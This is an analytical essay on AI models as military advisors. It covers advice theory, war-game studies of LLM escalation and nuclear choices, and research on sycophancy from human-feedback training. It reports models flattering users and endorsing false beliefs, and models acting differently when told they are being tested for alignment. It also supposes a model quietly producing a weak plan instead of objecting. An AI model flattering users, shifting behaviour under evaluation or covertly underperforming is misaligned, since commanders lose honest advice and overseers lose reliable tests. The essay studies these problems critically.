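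Rosen, whose theory gives promotion paths a central role, searched for clear-cut cases of harmful innovation in the US military and reported finding none, though the Pentomic division looks like a strong candidate. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, points out that almost every theory in the field rests on innovations that improved performance. If researchers mostly study successes, their work will make resistance look more foolish than it is.

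Kuo's main case is British armor. Between the world wars, the British and German armies developed new ways of fighting with tanks. The Germans mechanized the combined-arms tactics of 1918, in which different kinds of troops support one another. The British built armored brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no help from other arms. These brigades did badly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942.

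Kuo blames a growing gap between what the army had to do and what it could afford. A service in that position is tempted to gamble on a new capability and to pay for it by cutting old ones, before it has good evidence that the new one works. In war it finds that the new capability cannot do the job alone and that its soldiers have lost the older skills. Kuo compares only two armies, which is too few to establish a general pattern, and presents the comparison as a test of whether the theory is plausible. War Room (2026), an Army War College publication, cites the case alongside a remark by Posen that neither innovation nor stability is good in itself.

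These cases support caution about new ideas more than they support ignoring dissenters. The Pentomic division and Future Combat Systems were the Army leadership's own plans. Once the Army had adopted the Pentomic division, an advisor who warned that its battle groups were too small would have been the one contradicting doctrine. Kuo's theory has the same implication, since a service short of money wants to believe in a cheap new weapon. In 2026, the advice such a service accepts most easily may be that AI will let it do more with less.

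### Why a leader may prefer a like-minded advisor

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that when advice is imperfect, it can be rational for leaders to consult people who share their views, even though doing so looks like avoiding bad news. Calvert assumed only that the leader wants the best outcome and that knowledge and advice are imperfect in specified ways. The result holds even if biased advice is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear than other advice.

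Biased advice can be useful because advice reduces a lot of evidence to a short answer, such as yes or no, and the meaning of a "no" depends on who gives it. If a general who nearly always favors attacking advises against an attack, something is probably badly wrong with the plan. The same advice from someone who opposes most attacks tells the leader much less. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this idea to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can warn a leader of a danger in a way that a neutral advisor's cannot.

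Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, turned Calvert's argument into a game small enough to work through by hand. A leader must decide whether to go ahead with a project. Its value to the leader is the leader's own leaning toward it plus a part that only the advisor can see. The advisor also has a leaning, which the leader knows, and reports only "good" or "bad".

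For example, suppose the unknown part is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to +10, and the leader's leaning is +4. Without advice, the leader goes ahead and expects to gain 4.

| Advisor's leaning | Advisor reports "bad" when the unknown part is | How often | Leader's response to "bad" | Leader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, same as the leader | below −4 | 30% | cancels | 4.9 |
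| 0, neutral | below 0 | 50% | cancels | 4.5 |
| −3, opposed | below +3 | 65% | goes ahead anyway | 4.0 |

The like-minded advisor objects exactly when the leader would object with the same knowledge. The neutral one also stops some projects that the leader would have wanted. The opposed advisor objects so often that the leader still expects a gain of 0.5 after hearing "bad". The leader therefore ignores the warning and does no better than with no advisor. With these numbers, the leader ignores a warning from anyone whose leaning is below −2.

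All three advisors know the unknown part perfectly, so accuracy alone does not get an advisor heard. A commander who thinks an AI model is inherently reluctant to use force may reasonably discount its warnings, however good its data is.

The same logic applies to the earlier example, in which doctrine is right in 80 of 100 situations. An advisor that leans toward doctrine might wrongly dissent in only 5 percent of those 80 situations and correctly dissent in 40 percent of the 20 where doctrine is wrong. It would then dissent 12 times and be right in 8 of them, so the officer should follow its dissent, which raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 84. The even-handed 75 percent advisor spots more of doctrine's errors, 15 out of 20, but its dissent alone never gives the officer enough reason to act. A model that an armed force has tuned on its own manuals may therefore be worth following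 when it dissents, though it will fail to flag most of doctrine's mistakes.

Other theorists have found reasons to want some disagreement. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied advisors who want the same things as the leader but start with different beliefs. An advisor whose beliefs differ more from the leader's works harder to find evidence but reveals less of it. On balance, the leader should still choose an advisor who disagrees at least a little. It is unclear how far this applies to AI advisors, which may not need disagreement to motivate them to search.

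*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal advisor, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. If both biases are small and consulting is not too burdensome, the leader should hear both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader should drop the loyal advisor, because a biased expert is more likely to be truthful as the only advisor. A lone expert's report moves the decision a long way, so a false one risks moving it further than even the expert wants. If the bias grows further still, the leader should drop the expert and return to the loyal advisor. If the leader is unsure of the expert's bias and later finds it smaller than feared, it can make sense to consult both again.

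### AI advisors whose leaning is hard to know

In Letterie and Swank's version of Calvert's argument, the leader knows which way the advisor leans. A general often knows this about a colleague of twenty years. An AI advisor's leaning is harder to know, because small changes in the question can change it.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Each scenario set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost to low or high. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times with and ten times without an extra sentence stating that it was "tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 judgments. The extra sentence cut average willingness to start the war from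 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Every model became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which fact mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilians.

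So a ministry that tests a model openly before buying it may learn little about which way the model's advice will lean in a headquarters. The experiment was very artificial, since it used one blunt sentence, gave no operational detail and asked for a single number. But both versions gave the same facts about each war, and a commander who saw only one answer could not tell how much of it came from the wording.

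A model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put about 9,500 prompts on nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and shuffled the order of the options. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect sound advice, because countries differ in their situations and policies. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of every model's answers.

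Inconsistency limits a model's accuracy. If a model gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question only three times out of four, it is at most 75 percent accurate on that question. That is too low to overturn a doctrine that deserves 80 percent confidence. The staff can detect the inconsistency by asking the same question five times, which would hardly work with a human advisor, who would remember the first answer. Agreement would still not prove the answer sound. Gemini, for example, was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

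Deadlines can also change how a model behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. With a deadline it won three quarters of its games, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. An advisor that never suggested concessions would be little use to a leader who needed to be told to give way.

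Even the language a model reasons in can affect what it decides. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. When the player was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

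Models also lean in different directions, so an institution's choice of model affects the advice it gets. In 90 crisis simulations with older models, LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.9 (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*).

People's choices vary too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both human participants and models chose more severe actions in the second round of a simulation than in the first. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether colonels' answers would have matched on more than 43 percent of the prompts.

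### How far prompting reduces escalation

Some researchers think the alarm about language models escalating conflicts is premature, because users can easily make them escalate less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a well-known war game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and scored how far it escalated. Giving the model an approximately 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the average score by only 8 percent. Telling it to think about balancing objectives against the risk of provoking the adversary cut the score by 28 percent, and telling it to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 percent. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's output cut the score by 48 percent. They ran each version only ten times and tested only this model, which they chose because they expected it to be harder to control than larger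 ones.

Adl and Williams found something similar in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight larger models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its usual level, at least in English.

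This result helps anyone who wants a calmer model, but it weakens the case for treating the model's dissent as independent evidence. If one added instruction can more than halve a model's escalation, a staff that wants war could presumably find another that raises it, and the commander would then be hearing the opinion of whoever wrote the prompt.

Almost all of these experiments concern choices with no agreed right answer, such as whether to threaten a nuclear strike. They give a commander good reason to put little weight on a single recommendation about war and peace. They are much less informative about a forecast that a bridge will not carry a certain tank, where the model's answer may be far more stable and someone can check it.

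### Keeping score

The case for resisting depends on numbers that few institutions have. The officer in the first example was 80 percent confident in doctrine. If doctrine were actually right only 65 percent of the time, dissent from the same advisor, who is right 75 percent of the time, would leave it only 38 percent likely to be right, and the officer should change the plan. An armed force that has never counted how often its doctrine gives the right answer cannot tell which case it is in. Its own impression of how well doctrine works is a poor guide, as the US Army's long faith in pairing Apaches with Shadow drones showed.

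The institution also needs to record how often the advisor is right, including when its advice was rejected. The advisor in the earlier example is equally likely to be 90 percent accurate or no better than a coin flip. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that it is the accurate kind by 1.8. After two correct answers, the chance is 76 percent and the advisor's expected accuracy is just over 80 percent, barely enough for its next dissent to outweigh doctrine. After five, the chance is 95 percent and the expected accuracy is 88 percent. A single wrong answer divides the odds by five, which undoes almost three correct ones. An institution that checks its advisor's answers could therefore lose its justification for ignoring a good advisor quite quickly.

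Real cases are harder because the possible accuracy rates are closer together. It takes roughly 300 checked answers to distinguish an advisor who is right 75 percent of the time from one who is right 80 percent of the time with reasonable confidence. No general will collect that many answers from a human advisor on important questions, but a staff could give an AI system 300 past or simulated problems in a day and score doctrine on the same set. The model may have read how the past problems turned out, which would make them too easy. A good score on supply forecasts would also be weak evidence that it can judge an enemy's intentions.

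Some advice is also hard to score. If a commander goes ahead with an attack that the advisor predicted would fail, the result shows whether the prediction was right, but if the commander rejects the advisor's recommendation of a different attack, nobody learns how that attack would have gone.

The record may not last, either. Jensen and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the specific versions they tested, and vendors replace their models often. A new version may be better, but the staff cannot assume the old score still applies. Doctrine usually keeps its authority from one edition to the next, whether or not anyone has checked it.

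## The view that AI advisors will be made to agree

The earlier calculations assumed that the officer hears the advisor's conclusion. But an AI advisor may never deliver an unwelcome conclusion, because the people who build it, set it up and buy it all have reasons to prefer an advisor that agrees with its users. This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train models on human approval, armed forces adapt them to doctrine and to particular commanders, and governments decide which suppliers to keep.

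### How training on approval produces agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then adjust it using people's judgments, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores any answer. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

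*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this process can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose a user states a false belief, and people prefer an answer that endorses it to one that corrects it 60 percent of the time. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so the endorsing answer scores about 0.41 higher. Training then multiplies the odds that the model endorses the belief by 1.5 to the power β, where β is how hard the developers push the model toward high scores. A model that endorsed the belief in 20 percent of its answers before this stage would do so in 27 percent afterward if β is 1, and in 65 percent if β is 5.

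The effect depends heavily on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. If it had done so only once in a thousand answers, the same push with β at 5 would leave it agreeing less than 1 percent of the time. Training on approval therefore does little harm where the model already gives the right answer consistently, and much more where its answers vary. A commander needs no independent opinion on the range of a howitzer, because the model will get that right anyway. A model's answers vary on questions like whether the enemy will counterattack.

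Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, the model endorsed more false beliefs on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and fewer on the rest.

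People might prefer the agreeing answer because it feels kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, the problem should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. An armed force would create this situation if it collected ratings from the officers who use its AI advisor. Having other officers rate the answers might not help much, since they learned the same doctrine.

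OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Futurism adds that OpenAI had disregarded dissenting reports from expert testers about the model's behavior.

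In theory, developers can correct this by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the 60 percent example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the effect exactly. But this works only if developers know that the belief is false. They know the capital of France, but not whether a contested piece of doctrine is true, which is what an armed force would want the advisor's opinion on. If they penalized all agreement instead, the model would object to good plans as readily as to bad ones.

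### Yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes the same incentive in human organizations, among workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective judgment. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough idea of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate, but the boss cannot observe the effort or check the result, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own idea.

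Suppose a commander privately thinks that a river crossing will take six days. A staff officer who doesn't know this should study the river, because a careful estimate is also the best guess at the commander's figure. If the officer knows the commander's figure and the study suggests ten days, the officer has an incentive to report seven or eight. The commander then receives an estimate based partly on their own opinion and mistakes it for confirmation.

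Prendergast concludes that an organization may do better without incentive pay in such cases, because people will be more honest when less depends on the supervisor's verdict. The desire to conform also tends to centralize decisions. The AI equivalent of dropping incentive pay would be to stop training advisors on their users' approval, but developers would then lose a signal that often shows when an answer is bad.

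Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes men usually make theirs plain. One explanation it offers is that a boss's own superiors judge the boss partly by whether subordinates agree. Military commanders have a better reason to state their views, because their staff can't plan without knowing what they want. But commanders issue this guidance before the staff drafts any courses of action, so everyone also learns which answer would please them. An officer who pastes the guidance into a chatbot gives the chatbot the same information.

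Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reached a related result about newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, newspapers want a reputation for accuracy. Readers cannot check most stories, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe, which is reasonable if their beliefs are mostly right. A newspaper therefore gains credibility by slanting its reports toward its readers' expectations, even if neither the newspaper nor its readers want slanted news. An AI advisor's supplier faces the same pressure, since each dissent makes the advisor look less accurate until somebody checks the answers.

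The bias shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth later, and a simplified model shows how much checking this might take. Suppose an armed force later checks a share *f* of its advisor's answers and rewards the accurate ones. For the answers it can't check, it rewards agreement with doctrine. If the advisor thinks doctrine is wrong with probability *q*, dissent earns a reward with probability *fq*, and agreement earns one with probability *f*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *f*). Dissent is more likely to be rewarded only if *q* is greater than 1/(2*f*). If the force checks 60 percent of the answers, the advisor must be more than about 83 percent sure that doctrine is wrong before dissent has the better chance of reward. If the force checks half or fewer, dissent never has the better chance, however sure the advisor is.

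A language model can learn to agree with the people it advises even without a career or reputation to protect, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason they scored well.

### How agreeable current models are

The broadest measurement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. Some requests came from an online forum whose members vote on who is to blame in a personal conflict. On 2,000 posts where members had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

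The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their behavior. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, some people believed that a person had written the advice, while others knew it came from an AI. Those who knew rated the AI less favorably, but the sycophantic advice influenced them just as much.

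These experiments compared a model that approves with one that disapproves. They had no neutral version and no group that decided without AI, so they do not show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. They also dealt with quarrels with friends and relatives, which are far from military planning. One finding still seems relevant to a headquarters, which is that sycophantic advice had more influence on people who thought its source was objective. Participants often described models that merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair". An officer who discounts praise from an ambitious subordinate may see less reason to discount it from a machine.

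Developers can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to change its opinions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when the question came with a mistaken belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false beliefs.

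The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost some general knowledge. A ministry that relied on such tests would miss the change. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on responses rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer. That is encouraging for armed forces, because officers already write to one another in a similar style.

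### Fitting the advisor to its user

An armed force that receives a trained model from a developer can still change the model's behavior in several ways. The easiest is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask for warmth, the effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training, but one model's performance still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs.

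In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a chatbot with an ordinary system prompt was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. When they added an instruction to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning, the difference rose to 59 points. A contractor who told a planning tool to "support the commander's intent" would presumably not be trying to suppress objections, but a model might respond to that instruction in much the same way.

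Doctrine can enter an AI advisor through further training, the documents it may consult, and the rules for ranking what it finds. Earlier sections described how tuning on manuals can narrow the options a model produces. Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, an article in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, argues that the bigger danger comes after the options are produced. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval officer, thinks AI systems can generate surprising scenarios well enough, but that they then give these scenarios low confidence scores, and briefings designed to save the commander's time leave them in an annex. Commanders accept what fits doctrine because they only have to justify departures from it, and in the next round, planners treat that acceptance as evidence that the assumptions were sound.

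Ranking by confidence is a bad way to decide what a commander should read. Suppose the enemy has three possible responses to a plan. The first has a 70 percent chance of happening and would delay the plan by one day, the second has a 25 percent chance and would delay it by three days, and the third has a 5 percent chance and would delay it by sixty. A list ordered by likelihood puts the sixty-day response last. But that response accounts for three of the roughly four and a half days of average delay, so a list ordered by expected delay would put it first.

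Srivatsan applies the argument to the 2026 war with Iran. He claims that decision-support tools rated attacks on the Gulf's energy industry and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as unlikely, and that these risks ended up in annexes. The article reproduces none of the tools' output, so readers cannot tell whether the software, the staff or the commanders discounted these risks. Enemies have also often surprised people who were not using AI. His account is best read as a hypothesis, which investigators could check by comparing the tools' output with the briefings.

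On June 9, 2026, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published a similar warning, calling AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The article blamed training methods and human feedback. It predicted that sycophantic models would distort assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm choices that commanders had already made, leading to miscalculation and avoidable losses. This too is an argument, and Liu reports no incidents or measurements to support it. It does show that Western critics of military AI are not alone in this worry, though China's leaders, who distrust their own generals, may have additional reasons to want advisors that contradict them.

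The most personal configuration is an assistant that learns from one commander over many years. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical one for the commander of a battlegroup, a mixed force of 600 to 1,200 soldiers. It has trained alongside the commander and learned the commander's style, blind spots and signs of fatigue. If the commander tends to advance faster than supplies can follow, the assistant warns them in time to slow down. It also plays the enemy and looks for flaws in the plan.

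The same knowledge would make it an excellent yes man. In Prendergast's model, conformity depends on how well the subordinate can guess the superior's opinion, and an assistant with years of records could guess it better than anyone. Whether it would use those records to challenge or please the commander depends on what its developers reward. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the chatbot's new memory of past conversations made its sycophancy worse.

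The Cove also argues that if the assistant disagreed with the battlegroup's intelligence officer, a young captain whom the commander had known for a few weeks, the commander would probably side with the assistant. A personal advisor that had drifted toward its commander's views could therefore withhold its own objections and also lead the commander to discount objections from the headquarters staff.

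### What governments buy

Models differ in how readily they object, so a buyer partly determines how much dissent it will get when it chooses one. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on business decisions. When a manager's instructions rested on flawed assumptions, some models challenged the assumptions and others tended to comply. A purchasing office that chose a model by asking users which they liked might well get a compliant one, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality.

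Governments also attach conditions to what they buy. These can limit use, meaning what the customer may do with a model, such as whether it may help operate a weapon, or content, meaning what the model may tell the customer. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. An advisor that is available for every lawful purpose can still report that a plan will fail, and a supplier that forbids many uses can still sell a model that flatters its users in every use it allows.

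The best-known American dispute was about how the government could use AI. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces were already using on classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

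Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials answered that they did not intend to do either, that the law already governed both, and that a private supplier should have no say over which lawful operations the military carries out. The Pentagon's position has some merit even for people who share Anthropic's concerns, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether a tool will work, and voters cannot remove a company's executives.

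This dispute did not require Claude to agree with anybody, but it could still affect advice indirectly. Other suppliers saw that a company could be punished for openly disagreeing with the customer, and the easiest precaution is to supply a model that never embarrasses an official. Refusing a task can also be a form of dissent, and a contract that rules out refusals leaves the model free to object only in words. But the Pentagon was punishing a company over its terms, which does not mean it would punish one whose model called a plan unworkable. Researchers could look for an effect by giving the same flawed plans to successive versions of each supplier's model and counting the objections.

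Federal rules on neutrality come closer to regulating what an advisor may say. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must seek the truth, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. The White House budget office issued instructions for applying the order in December 2025. The order permits exceptions for national security systems, but Hegseth's strategy contains a similar rule. It makes objectivity a main criterion for purchases and bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

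Supporters can fairly claim that these rules protect unwelcome advice. An officer could cite the order in complaining about a model that hides a plan's weaknesses to please a general, since such a model is not truthful. Developers influence their models' opinions, and a government has good reason to refuse an advisor with a hidden political agenda. Critics reply that officials decide what counts as ideology, and that the order makes a supplier pay for removing its product if the government ends the contract for a violation. If an AI advisor found that one of the administration's personnel policies was hurting recruitment, officials might disagree about whether the finding was honest analysis or bias. The rules are much less likely to affect a finding that tanks need more infantry support.

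The neutrality principle also has a loophole that allows sycophancy. It forbids developers from building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model that gave all users the judgments they hoped for could satisfy this wording while failing the requirement to seek the truth. It might also do well on a test of political balance because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a preference for agreement can favor opposite opinions on the same subject, depending on who is asking. A government that wants an honest advisor would have to test whether a model's answer stays the same when the user's stated opinion changes.

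### Evidence that agreeable advisors still change minds

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the most serious challenge to this view. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks included forecasting a company's earnings, investing money, dividing a sum with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. The researchers took almost all 30 from an earlier study, so they could not pick tasks that would favor a particular result.

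Participants first read about the decision and stated which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided without help. On others they chatted for about three minutes before deciding, either with an ordinary chatbot or with the version instructed to boost their confidence. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The default opening message to the chatbot described the task and the participant's leaning, but participants could edit it.

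The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet chatting with it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between the two groups' average choices was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, though each person did not necessarily move that far. The gap narrowed significantly in ten tasks and widened significantly in one. People also became somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

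More sycophancy weakened the effect, but even the version with extra encouragement did not push people further apart than having no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82 percent had expected even the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

The likely explanation is that biased advice can still give a person more new arguments for the side they have neglected. Suppose there are five good arguments for a choice and five against it, and someone who favors it has thought of four of the arguments for and one against. A chatbot picks three arguments for and two against at random. On average, the person hears 0.6 new arguments for the choice and 1.6 new ones against it, even though the chatbot favored their side.

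Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the market would make sycophancy worse. They sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than others did.

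This may not contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues that participants preferred the sycophantic model, because they compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreeableness with an exaggerated form. People may like an advisor that is on their side but find one that gushes tiresome. If so, customer demand will neither reduce the present level of sycophancy nor increase it much.

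### Why commanders may be different

The participants had formed their leanings a minute or two earlier, about problems they had never seen before, and had told nobody else, so they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A general may have taught a doctrine for twenty years, announced a plan to several thousand people and promised a superior that it will work. The experiment's short conversations gave people information they lacked, but a general may already know the main objections and have reasons for rejecting them. The effect was about as strong in complex and strategic tasks as in simple ones, which is some evidence that it could carry over to harder problems, but none of the tasks involved a commitment like the general's.

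Participants also read the chatbot's answers themselves, whereas in a headquarters an officer often asks the question and decides which parts of the answer to pass on. In the example with five arguments on each side, suppose the staff removes the two opposing arguments before the briefing. The commander then hears 0.6 new arguments in favor and none against, so the same advice reinforces the original view. A model's few objections are valuable only if they reach the commander, so if Srivatsan's account is correct, his annexes would matter more than the model's tone.

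A chatbot can also reinforce a person's mistaken view through the evidence it selects. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and received another example from a chatbot. When the examples were drawn at random, regardless of the guesses, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent when GPT-5.1 chose the examples with no special instructions. Participants did about as badly with this ordinary chatbot as with a version told to supply examples that fitted their guesses, and the ordinary chatbot also made them more confident.

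In such a task, a user can reason perfectly from true examples and still go wrong because of how the chatbot chose them. If a user guesses that the numbers rise by two and the chatbot picks 8, 10, 12 to fit that guess, the user learns almost nothing about whether it is right, but will treat the example as support if they assume it came up by chance. An AI advisor asked for historical cases relevant to a planned river crossing could mislead a commander in the same way by finding five successful crossings and leaving out the failures. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study could read the whole problem themselves, while a commander often sees only the reports that the system retrieves.

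Finally, their evidence about demand concerns people choosing a chatbot for their own use. A ministry buys for thousands of officers, and the people who sign the contract may care more about avoiding embarrassment than about whether any one officer finds the advice useful. They might therefore choose a blander product than the officers would. But they might choose a better one if the ministry tests models for sycophancy before buying, which individual users can hardly do.

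An AI advisor might also disagree without saying so. If training had left a model reluctant to help with a certain kind of mission, it could produce a weak plan instead of objecting, and the commander would not learn of the objection.

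## The view that AI advice will be heard where human dissent is not

If an AI advisor objects openly and its objection reaches the person in charge, it may get a better hearing than an officer who made the same point, because human dissent often fails for reasons to do with the dissenter. Colleagues may suspect the officer of ambition or of speaking for a rival service, and the officer may get only ten minutes at the end of a briefing to change their minds. In principle, an AI advisor would avoid most of these problems.

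### Four advantages, and how well they hold up

Officers who contradict a plan risk their promotion, so many keep quiet and others soften their objections. An AI advisor has no career to protect and can keep raising the same objection, but the people around it have something to lose. Its supplier wants the next contract, and Fortune reported that the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label threatened many of Anthropic's commercial relationships. The staff officer who presents the model's objection at a briefing also has a career to protect, though reporting a machine's finding is probably safer than defending the same opinion as one's own. Commanders could therefore hear more dissent, even if they do not trust the machine.

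An AI advisor's objection is also less informative because the AI has nothing to lose by objecting. Suppose officers object only when they are at least 90 percent sure that a plan will fail, because objecting is dangerous, while an AI advisor objects whenever it thinks failure is more likely than not. An officer's objection should then worry the commander more, even if both are equally good judges. The commander can correct for this by asking the AI how likely the plan is to fail, as long as someone has checked that plans it gives a 90 percent chance of failing do fail about nine times in ten.

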